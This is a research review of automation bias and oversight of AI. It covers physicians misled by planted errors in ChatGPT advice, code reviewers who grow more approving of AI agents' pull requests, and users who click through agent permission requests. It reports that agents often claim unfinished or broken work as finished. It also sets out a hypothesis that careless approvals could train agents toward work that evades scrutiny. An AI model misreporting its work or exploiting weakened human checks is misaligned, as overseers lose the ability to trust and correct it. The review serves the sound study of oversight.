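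The benefit of teaching is less certain than the NASA report suggests. The report gives an F statistic, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, of 12.80. If 32 of the 96 crews received each kind of training, the published averages and standard deviations imply a value of about 3.8. A value that large would still be unlikely by chance (p ≈ 0.03). Teaching people about the errors prevented an average of about 1.25 errors compared with the usual instructions, with a 95 percent range of roughly 0.4 to 2.1. Compared with an order to verify, it prevented 0.72, with a range that includes zero. The same calculations don't rule out a useful effect from the order itself, so Skitka's conclusion that it had none is too strong.

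The lesson may have helped with wrong directions but not with missed events because a direction on the screen can remind people to check it, whereas a missed event gives them no reminder. Dismukes and Nowinski found that pilots likewise forgot intended actions when nothing around them reminded them. The students had been told to watch the gauges even when the aid was silent, but they had to remember this without a reminder while tracking a target. The Berlin students who had practised with missed alarms did look more often during silent periods. Practice may therefore build a routine of looking that an explanation cannot, although no experiment here compared the two methods on the same task.

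### Can training prevent automation bias?

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research and concluded that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". They found it in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals. They also concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

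If "prevented" means eliminated, the experiments support the claim. Students who had learned about both kinds of error still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong directions, and 2 of the 11 who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the next one. But training does make a difference, although readers could easily take the sentence to mean otherwise. Skitka's article had already reported fewer commission errors after training, and the Berlin group had reported better checking after practice with failures. Two years after the review, Manzey and colleagues themselves suggested that experience of failures may be an effective countermeasure.

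A more pessimistic possibility is that practising with an aid that never fails creates the reliance. This possibility matters most for the claim that training can entrench unsafe shortcuts, but the experiments hardly test it. When students who practised with a failing aid check more than students who practised with a perfect one, the failures may have made the first group more careful, or the perfect record may have made the second group careless. The Berlin studies did not include a group that had never practised with the aid, which would be needed to separate these explanations.

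The limited evidence available gives the pessimistic explanation little support. Among students who had seen no earlier failure, 3 of 22 followed the wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones, compared with 6 of 22 after 5 correct ones. The difference is well within chance, and it is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if a perfect record made students careless. In the experiment with three versions of the aid, students gradually stopped viewing readings that were useful but not essential. They kept viewing about 93.5 percent of the essential ones throughout, which looks more like learning to check efficiently than losing the habit of checking.

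Students who used the version that also carried out the repairs took one shortcut. They tended not to adjust the system by hand and watch how it responded, which they needed to do to confirm the most complicated diagnoses. They did not have to operate those controls during repairs, so they may have stopped thinking of them as part of the job. This fits the idea that people drop a check when it takes effort and the routine no longer calls for it, but the cause would be the division of work between person and machine rather than anything they were taught.

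All of this happened within a few hours. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that such effects develop over months and years in real work, and that laboratory experiments may overestimate or underestimate their strength. The students always had other tasks to do, and none of the experiments compared them with undistracted students, so the results don't show how much distraction adds to the effects.

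### From fault diagnosis to AI

The aids in these studies were simple. AFIRA chose among a handful of known faults, and a student could usually confirm its answer with two to four readings. Someone who checks an AI-written program or medical summary has no fixed list of needed readings, so it is unclear what a verification score should count. That person may also be unable to produce the answer alone, whereas the Berlin students had to show they could do so before taking part.

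Later research on AI advice nevertheless grew out of this work and uses its terms. Kücking (2024) applied automation bias to AI support for clinicians assessing wounds. Non-specialists stood to gain most from the support but were also the most likely to be misled by it, and Kücking recommended specialised training. Trials with doctors and other users of language models are needed to find out whether such training would work, because the earlier experiments tested students on faults they already knew how to find.

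## Whether trained people catch errors in AI advice

In the summer of 2025, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six fictitious patients with optional help from ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a large language model (a program that generates text). All had completed 20 hours of training on what such models can do, how to phrase questions to them and how to judge their answers critically. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, of the Lahore University of Management Sciences, and colleagues tested whether physicians with this training would still follow wrong advice, and reported the trial in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*.

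Half the physicians, chosen at random, could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as the model had written them. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. Everyone had 75 minutes, or about 12 minutes a case, and could also use conventional references. Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group they came from, based on the possible diagnoses listed, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

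| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted gap, with 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

Averages over all six cases understate how much the errors lowered scores on the three flawed ones. If both groups did equally well where the advice was sound, the whole unadjusted difference of 11.6 points came from the flawed cases. On those, the physicians who saw errors would have scored about 23 points lower than the other group, at roughly 62 percent. The same calculation gives about 62 percent for the first-choice diagnosis. Scores varied more in the group that saw errors (a standard deviation of 30.5 points, against 19.7), as they would if the errors badly misled some physicians and left others unaffected.

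About 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The errors could not mislead participants who never opened the advice, so the effect on those who read it was probably larger than the average effect. But errors were so frequent, appearing in half the cases, that some physicians may have become suspicious partway through. Rarer errors might mislead more of them.

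The trial shows that physicians with 20 hours of AI training remain vulnerable to wrong advice. It cannot show whether the training helped, did nothing or taught them to rely on ChatGPT, because every participant had been trained. The course helped a lot if untrained physicians would have lost 25 points, but did harm if they would have lost only 5, perhaps by making physicians more comfortable with the tool. Either is conceivable for a course that teaches people both to use a chatbot well and to doubt it. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial with 60 participants, also recruited only physicians with AI training.

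### Which control group would settle it

The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), states that the aim is to measure the extent and patterns of automation bias. The researchers measured this bias by the gap between the groups. In a reply, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source harms reasoning. A physician who hears a wrong opinion from a respected colleague will also tend to do worse. The gap therefore shows that bad advice did harm, but not that it mattered whether the advice came from a machine.

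They are right about what the gap can prove. A missed diagnosis does the patient the same harm whatever its cause, but the remedy depends on the cause. If physicians follow a chatbot no more readily than a colleague, a course about chatbots may address the wrong problem, and physicians may need more practice in checking all kinds of advice.

The comparison group creates another difficulty, because it received correct advice. Some of the gap may be help that one group got, rather than harm that the other suffered. Suppose, purely for illustration, that physicians working alone would have scored 80 percent. Using the estimates above, the average score with advice would be

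84.9 − 23.2 × e,

where e is the share of cases in which the advice contains an error like the planted ones. This stays above 80 as long as e is below about 0.21. ChatGPT would then help on average unless more than one case in five contained such an error, even though it misled physicians in the cases where it was wrong.

Studies that included a group without advice have found harm. Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, randomly assigned 111 novice medical students to different kinds of AI explanation. Misleading explanations significantly lowered accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it over no explanation. Novices may gain less from a correct explanation than physicians do, so the balance of benefit and harm could be different for the physicians in Pakistan.

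No single control group would answer every question about the trial.

| Question | Comparison needed |
|---|---|
| Did bad advice do harm, or did good advice help? | Flawed advice against no advice |
| Does it matter that the advice comes from a machine? | The same flawed advice, credited to ChatGPT or to a colleague |
| Did physicians skip the check, or check and misjudge? | A record of what they looked up before answering |
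| Did the training help? | Physicians assigned at random to take the course or not, with flawed and correct advice in each group |

The last comparison, between the gap among trained physicians and the gap among untrained physicians, bears most directly on whether training entrenches reliance, but it needs many more people. The published range implies a standard error of about 2.9 points for one gap, so the difference between two such gaps would have a standard error of about 2.9 × √2 ≈ 4.1 points. With 22 physicians in each of the four groups, researchers would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference only if it were about 11.5 points or more. To detect a difference of 5 points with the same probability, they would need around 470 physicians in total.

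### Cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides some evidence on the source of advice. It tested 236 cadets at West Point, which trains future US Army officers, in May 2025. It compared them with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The members of the public were all aged 25 or under and had some university education.

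Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more images, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether the advice was right.

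Both groups changed their answers almost as often for a human analyst as for an AI. That supports Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu, although these figures combine right and wrong advice. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested, while the description made hardly any difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-judged trust. Trusting a well-tested system more is sensible in real use, but it could not have helped here, because the adviser described as well tested was right no more often than the other.

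Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of the easier rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds with wrong advice and allowed for age, sex, practice scores and views of AI, the predicted rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for the public. They estimated that the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were about 40 percent of the public's, with a 95 percent range of roughly 20 to 80 percent.

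The study also reports that the two groups rejected correct advice equally often, in about 45 percent of rounds. That finding looks doubtful because the study seems to count cadets who were right at first, received matching advice and kept their answer as having rejected correct advice. Four of the nine conditions offered AI advice, so 236 cadets with five easier rounds each should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The analysis covers 516, so it must include nearly all the rounds in which the advice matched the cadet's first answer.

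The finding that cadets resisted wrong advice better is more convincing, but it is hard to credit to their training. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and decisions with serious consequences, but it also selects its students, and cadets have career reasons to take a military task seriously. The cadets were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the public sample. They also took the test three years after the public sample, when AI tools were more familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the delay makes little difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause.

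A more basic difference is that cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52 percent, which is close to guessing when there are only two possible answers. A person who is guessing has no good reason to reject advice, so some of what the study counts as automation bias may be inability to do the task. The statistical model accounts for practice scores, but five rounds measure skill only roughly. Testing cadets when they arrive and again before they graduate would remove much of the selection problem. Randomly choosing which cadets take the AI course first would be better still.

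### Courses and warnings compared with none

A classroom study in France did include an untrained group. Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, gave 76 pupils aged 13 to 15 a two-hour workshop on how language models work and fail, with practice in judging answers on topics unrelated to the later test. Two days later, these pupils and 40 untrained pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested question for the chatbot. Half of these questions left out something important and tended to produce vague or incomplete answers.

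Trained pupils accepted 51.5 percent of the poor questions, compared with 66.7 percent for the other pupils. When trained pupils accepted one, they were about twice as likely to ask a follow-up (59.2 percent against 27.9 percent). They also judged more accurately whether the chatbot's answers were correct. Their final marks were only slightly better, at 11.4 out of 20 compared with 10.3.

The school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, so the trained pupils may have been better at science to begin with. Another 27 pupils took the workshop but missed the test. The workshop also did not cover checking facts against outside sources, which a physician facing a planted error has to do. Clerc and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Puppart and Aru, in which a short AI literacy course did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations.

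A warning is cheaper than a course and much easier to test. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark or light cells. An AI helped with the first 60 samples, but its mistakes were all in the same direction. People then classified another 25 samples without the AI.

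In the first experiment, 175 university students were each told either that the AI was wrong 20 percent of the time, that it was right 80 percent of the time, or nothing about its accuracy. Those told how often it was wrong followed fewer wrong suggestions, even though the two figures are equivalent, and were less likely to repeat the AI's mistake when they later worked alone. A general warning about errors and bias also made people less likely to repeat the mistake. But in the third experiment, which added a group that never had the AI's help, people with the AI made more errors than that group, even after a warning.

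The carry-over matters for the claim about training because working with a faulty aid taught people a wrong response that they kept using without it. This happened within a single session, on a made-up task about which participants had no earlier knowledge. But physicians may be susceptible too. According to *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, they also struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

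Warnings can also lower people's trust in AI without changing how they use it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes an experiment in which a lesson about AI as a source of information lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce how much its false statements influenced their reasoning. It also cites a randomized trial in which warnings that ChatGPT can make mistakes failed. The warnings that worked came just before a simple visual task with a clear rule, so people who became suspicious could easily find the error. Someone reading a fluent paragraph about an unfamiliar subject may be just as suspicious and still not know which sentence is wrong.

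*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) describes an exercise in which 185 second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, ranked the possible diagnoses for a case, consulted a chatbot and ranked them again. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot as more influential than did students whose accuracy did not change. They could tell that it had changed their minds, but they apparently couldn't tell whether their rankings had become more accurate.

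### When correcting takes work

A reviewer may suspect an error and still let it pass because rejecting it means more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, cites an experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The experiment's full results are less worrying than this finding alone.

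In that experiment, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid online workers to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions against tables from company reports. Each screen gave a figure "according to the AI" and asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves, so they controlled every error. When they judged a figure wrong, half the workers only had to mark it as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct figure.

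People who had to enter the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Finding the right figure may have shown some of them that the AI was correct. Their accuracy was 68 percent, compared with 66 percent for the others, and this small advantage disappeared once Beck and colleagues allowed for differences between workers. Where a missed error does far more harm than a false alarm, as it usually does in medicine, having fewer false alarms does little to make up for missing more errors.

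Accepting a suggestion saved workers the extra step, which fits the premise that routine practice can reward a shortened action. But the screen layout created that reward, and nobody had trained these workers to accept suggestions. Ten screens are also too few to show whether acceptance became a habit.

Two other results were unexpected. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no meaningful difference. It also did not matter whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, whereas an early failure had made the Berlin students more careful with AFIRA. This may be because workers who did not notice the three early errors had no reason to distrust the fourth figure.

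Attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus. Workers who had expressed doubts about AI in a survey a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, despite raising more false alarms. Beck and colleagues did not create those doubts, so the result does not show that making people more sceptical would improve their checking.

### Knowing the subject

The workers' knowledge of the task made a larger difference than anything Beck and colleagues varied. Workers caught 82 percent of garbled numbers and about 77 percent of numbers copied from the wrong year or category. They caught 31 percent of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for counting emissions. On average, they spent the same time on right and wrong figures.

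Medical studies suggest the same about professional knowledge. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that experts were less likely than others to follow incorrect advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82 to 46 percent among the most experienced. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, those further along in their medical training were much less prone to automation bias.

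None of these researchers could assign expertise at random, and experienced radiologists differ from beginners in more than knowledge. Still, the pattern fits the cadets' better scores in practice. A course on how language models fail can give people a reason to check a model's answers, but they need to know the subject well enough to recognise a wrong one.

Even experts are easier to mislead if they read the advice before forming their own view. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians resisted wrong AI explanations better than laypeople, but deferred noticeably more when the AI's suggestion came first. In the West Point study, everyone had to answer before seeing any advice, which may have kept error rates low. The physicians in Pakistan, by contrast, could consult ChatGPT whenever they liked.

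### Telling physicians where to look

The same group in Lahore has since tested whether extra on-screen information can help physicians who already have training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 72 physicians into two groups. All had completed at least 10 hours of structured training with a language model, according to DecenTrialz's listing under the same title. Everyone diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and this time the advice shown to both groups contained deliberate errors in three cases.

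One group of physicians saw only the advice. The other also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic-light colour for the advice on each case. The score and colour were based on ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians with this information scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95 percent range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

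The second trial shows that training alone had left room for improvement. It does not show that the prompts closed half of the 14-point gap found in the first trial, because the two trials used different physicians and different versions of ChatGPT, and the second had no group with error-free advice.

The trial tested two prompts together, so it cannot show which of them worked. One, a general accuracy figure, resembles the warnings that Vicente and Matute studied. The other, a traffic light, is more specific because it marks which answers deserve a second look. A physician could respond to a red light by going back to the patient's symptoms, or could drop ChatGPT's answer just because three other models rated it poorly. A physician who does the latter is relying on several models instead of one, and risks accepting any wrong answer that gets a green light. Wrong answers may get a green light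 more often in practice than in the trial, because people planted the trial's errors deliberately, whereas language models may naturally share some mistakes.

### Working against the clock

These trials gave physicians several minutes for each case and no competing duties, so they provide little evidence about distraction. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, came closer to testing it by putting pathologists under time pressure. They asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate shown. Half the images in each session had a time limit.

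Because every expert had judged the same images without the AI, the researchers could identify cases in which it had turned a right answer into a wrong one. This happened about 7 percent of the time and was no more common under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth when experts were rushed. Experts gave the AI's estimate more weight when they were short of time. Those with more professional experience relied on it less. Overall, the AI improved experts' estimates and made up for some of the accuracy they lost by hurrying.

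The result partly supports the premise that distraction removes the thought that might correct an error. Hurried experts relied more on the AI, but they did not abandon correct judgments more often. A time limit also differs from an interruption, which can make people forget to check at all, as pilots forgot tasks they had put off. Rosbach and colleagues did not compare people with and without training in checking AI, so their experiment cannot show whether such training still works under time pressure. Researchers could test this by interrupting trained and untrained physicians partway through a case with a planted error and recording whether they return to the evidence before accepting the advice.

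## What routine approval teaches reviewers of AI work

The physicians in these trials judged a few cases each, but a software developer who works with AI agents may judge dozens of items a day for months. This practice trains the developer, even though nobody designed it to. While working, an agent may ask permission to run a command or read a file. When it finishes, it submits a pull request, which is a proposed change to a program's code that someone reviews before the project adopts it.

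Approving an item takes one click, while refusing it usually takes an explanation and another round of review. A fault in an approved item may surface weeks later in someone else's work, or never, so the reviewer, like a pilot who has stopped looking at the landing gear lights, gets little warning.

Managers can also reward speed. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. The company reached the target ten months later. By then each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment.

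Even reviewers who find faults may not learn whether reporting them made a difference. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors for three months as they reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with statistics students. The tutors found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections had any effect. A redesigned screen made the work more stimulating but did not remove this uncertainty. Their doubt was reasonable, since the project used their feedback to update the assistant only once.

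### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people become more approving as they review more code from AI agents. It used public records from open-source projects between January and July 2025, covering 11,429 reviews by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests.

| Measure | Earlier | Later | What the comparison covers |
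|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approved the code | 30.1% | 36.8% | Each reviewer's earlier and later halves |
| Reviews that approved the code | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenths of experience, pooled |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenths of experience, pooled |
| Median time from submission to review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Each reviewer's earlier and later halves |

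The two approval figures differ mainly because each half includes reviews from the middle of a person's experience, while the tenths compare only the extremes. If approval rose steadily from each tenth to the next, by 14.5 points in all, the gap between the halves would be

14.5 × 5/9 ≈ 8.1 points.

The first five published tenths average 29.3 percent and the last five average 36.7 percent, close to the figures for the halves. The tenths may also cover a different group of people, since a later paper on the same data gives almost identical figures for them but bases them on the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. The smaller rise is therefore the safer summary, because it covers all 400 reviewers and compares each person's earlier and later reviews. Of the 400, 52 percent became more approving, 28 percent became less so, and the rest did not change.

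The reviewers in this study became more approving, but in the last tenth, most reviews still ended in a comment or a request for changes.

### Better code, longer queues or less care

Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality, and they acknowledge that if the agents improved, approving more of their work was rational. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let q be the share of reviews in which the code is ready to adopt, a the chance that a reviewer approves ready code, and b the chance that a reviewer approves faulty code. Then

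approval rate = q × a + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose, with invented figures, that reviewers approve 90 percent of ready code and 5 percent of faulty code. The overall approval rate would rise from 30.1 to 36.8 percent if the share of ready code rose from about 30 to 37 percent and reviewers stayed as careful as before. It would rise just as much if the code stayed the same and reviewers approved 14.5 percent of faulty code instead of 5 percent. The approval rate alone therefore cannot show whether the code improved or reviewers missed nearly three times as many faults.

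Yu and colleagues checked indirectly, in several ways, whether better agents explain the rise. In one check, they estimated how each reviewer's approvals depended on experience and on the date. Approval rose with experience for 65 percent of the reviewers they could analyse, but with the date for only 46 percent. If updates to the agents had caused the rise, the date should have mattered more. However, experience and the date advance together, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate.

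The code could also improve as the reviewer gains experience. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that for 40.1 percent of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work. If that developer learns to give clearer instructions, the agent may write better code, and the developer would have good reason to approve more of it.

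Over the same months, approval of agents' code rose while approval of code written by people fell, from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June. Reviewers were therefore unlikely to be growing more lenient about everything. But the same pattern would be expected if the agents were improving, so it does not favour habituation (a weakening response to something met repeatedly without consequence) over that explanation.

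Yu and colleagues lean towards habituation as the explanation because the reviewers whose approval rose most also tended to cut their comments most (a correlation of −0.56). They argue that reviewers with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect as closely as before. This argument is weak because better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and someone who has found an agent reliable has good reason to inspect its work less. Comments are also a poor measure of how carefully a reviewer looked, because they record the problems the reviewer found.

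The longer wait suggests a backlog, though it was measured from when the agent submitted the code and so includes time when nobody was reading it. If reviewers had been approving code to clear a queue, slower reviews should have ended in approval more often. The average correlation between review time and approval was only 0.08, which could easily be due to chance.

The company that He and colleagues studied had a clear backlog, but developers reversed or repaired merged changes at the same rate as before, which is some evidence that reviewers' lighter checks were justified. The rate may also have stayed flat because automated reviewers, which now covered more pull requests than people did, caught what people missed, or because developers did not notice some faults. Approval can't be used as a measure of quality either, since *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reports that high acceptance rates and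 fast merging of agents' repairs were not consistently followed by better code.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, re-examined the same 400 reviewers and 11,429 reviews, so this does not independently confirm the rise in approval. They analysed the wording of 10,104 comments and found no steady decline in vocabulary, references to specific code or requests for action. The average comment was 17.6 words long in the first tenth of experience and 17.5 in the last. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but the comments did not become less substantial, which is weak evidence against the idea that reviewers had stopped thinking. Changes in approval also tended to come before changes in wording, so a company that monitored reviewers' wording for carelessness would probably notice it too late.

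Agarwal and colleagues, however, found that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50 percent in mid-2025 to about 14 percent by early 2026, roughly the rate for code written by people. Both trends could be real, because more pull requests may receive a review while each review becomes lighter. But agents' code appeared to get either more or less independent review than people's code, depending on whether the researchers counted the developer who had invoked the agent as a reviewer.

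### Telling trust from habit

Researchers could separate these explanations by controlling the quality of the code. They would recruit several hundred reviewers, give them pull requests with known faults, and randomly vary the frequency of faults and the length of the queue. After some months they would change one condition and record which faults people caught and how long they spent reading, to see whether they adapt, as in the laboratory tests for habit.

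| Reason for lighter checking | After reviewers learn that the code has got worse | After the queue gets shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Justified trust | They catch more faults again | Little change |
| Backlog | Little change | They catch more faults again |
| Habituation | They go on missing faults for some time | They go on missing faults for some time |

To test for habituation, the researchers should also give the same pull requests to new reviewers. If newcomers with the same information and workload caught many more faults than the experienced reviewers, that would suggest long practice had made the experienced reviewers less careful. A low catch rate before the change would not be enough to show this, because a reviewer who rightly trusts an agent also misses some rare faults.

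### Permission requests

Permission requests are a closer example of routine approval because users accept nearly all of them. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, reported in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97 percent. The same users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval.

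A high approval rate does not show that people have stopped reading. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfectly careful user would approve 99.9 percent of requests, and a user who approved without reading would approve all of them. Users may reject plans more often simply because plans contain more to disagree with.

Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. About 17 percent refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more requests.

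The fall from 17 to 5 percent is consistent with habituation, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest. But about 83 percent missed the command even early on, so repetition within the session explains only a small part of the failure. Some testers may have brought the habit from their own work, cared less because the project was not theirs, or not recognised the danger. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, which it used to justify replacing most requests with an automated check that blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

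Reviewers approve some unsafe actions because the request tells them too little. In an experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), participants approved 66 of 120 unsafe requests when they saw a conventional prompt, and 29 of 120 when they saw a fuller display designed around the action's consequences. Most of the improvement came from the added information, which could only have helped participants who were still reading. With the fuller display, participants also approved slightly fewer legitimate requests, 85.8 percent compared with 91.7 percent.

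Developers' own accounts suggest that both habit and choice affect how they approve requests. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 33.6 percent said they had become less careful about requests over time, and 20.6 percent said they approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". Yet 76.6 percent said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. People who adjust their checking to the risk are still making a decision, at least when they notice what the request is for.

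Anthropic found that 62 percent of users had at some point either turned off permission checks or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and experienced users in over 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. In the real coding sessions recorded in *SWE-chat* (2026), users interrupted or corrected the agent after about half of their prompts. These users seem to have moved their attention from individual steps to the direction of the work.

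Reviewers who watch the work still need to read the requests, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who used coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67 percent of the others, a difference well within chance. Care in one kind of checking apparently does not carry over to the other. Similarly, the Berlin students who had practised with missed alarms were no better at checking diagnoses.

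Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents did not report more careful review either. Of these developers, 70 percent said they often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of no such problem. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The knowledge probably did not make anyone careless, and better-informed developers may have been more candid. Developers working on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approval without close review for six of the seven kinds of action.

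For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, most of them experienced programmers and 12 of them employed at the same company as the researchers. The paper describes developers who aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight, for example by treating passing tests as a guarantee that code is correct. This shortcut is unsafe if the tests omit the case that fails and nobody else checks for it. The developers adopted it because agents' code is hard to review, so it probably began as a choice, even if it later became a habit.

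### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". Approval fatigue makes people less attentive, and because the agents do the work, people also lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. If developers then train new agents on users' approvals, careless approvals will reward agents for work that is easy to approve without scrutiny, such as confident summaries and oversimplified plans. Those agents will be harder to oversee, which will make the next round of approvals worse.

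The claim about attention has the most direct support. It comes from Anthropic's testers and from the developers who told Salerno and colleagues that they had become less careful. But tiredness within a session can pass with rest, so it is not evidence of a lasting loss of ability.

The evidence that skills fade is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people who rely on AI think less critically, and one that found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were using AI to do a task, not checking an agent's work. The argument about long oversight relies on Bainbridge and on later automation research, including studies of aviation. A direct test would measure how well the same developers find faults without help before and after a year of overseeing agents, and compare them with developers who kept writing their own code.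 None of the studies of reviewers described here did this. Reading agents' code may also preserve some skill, whereas a pilot watching an autopilot gets no practice at flying by hand.

The feedback loop is a hypothesis. Each link is plausible, since developers train models on people's ratings and users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable answers. But Mitchell and colleagues do not present a case in which tired reviewers' approvals made a later agent harder to oversee.

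They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to assess, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The rise in interruptions among experienced users suggests that some people are already adapting, but it does not show that they interrupt at the right moments.

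The comparison with aviation also depends on the machine seldom failing. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 41 percent of developers said agents often reported work as finished when parts were missing or broken. Such frequent failures give reviewers a reason to keep checking, as early failures did for the Berlin students. As agents improve, reviewers will see fewer faults and become more like a pilot whose landing gear lights have always been green.

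## Designing training and protocols that preserve verification

An employer who wants reviewers to keep checking an AI system that seldom fails has to give them practice at finding errors and procedures that leave time to look for them. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe research on AI oversight as mostly conceptual argument or controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. Most rules for designing such training and procedures therefore come from cockpits, control rooms and laboratories rather than from tests on people who oversee AI, and some may not carry over.

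### Rules for training

Suppose a hospital trains staff to check AI-written summaries of patients' records. If the fifth summary always contains a wrong dose, trainees will learn to look for a wrong dose in the fifth summary. The trainer should vary both the type of error and its position, and include runs of correct summaries between errors. Unpredictable practice clearly helped pilots at Delft in only one of their two surprise tests, so the practice errors have to resemble the ones that matter at work.

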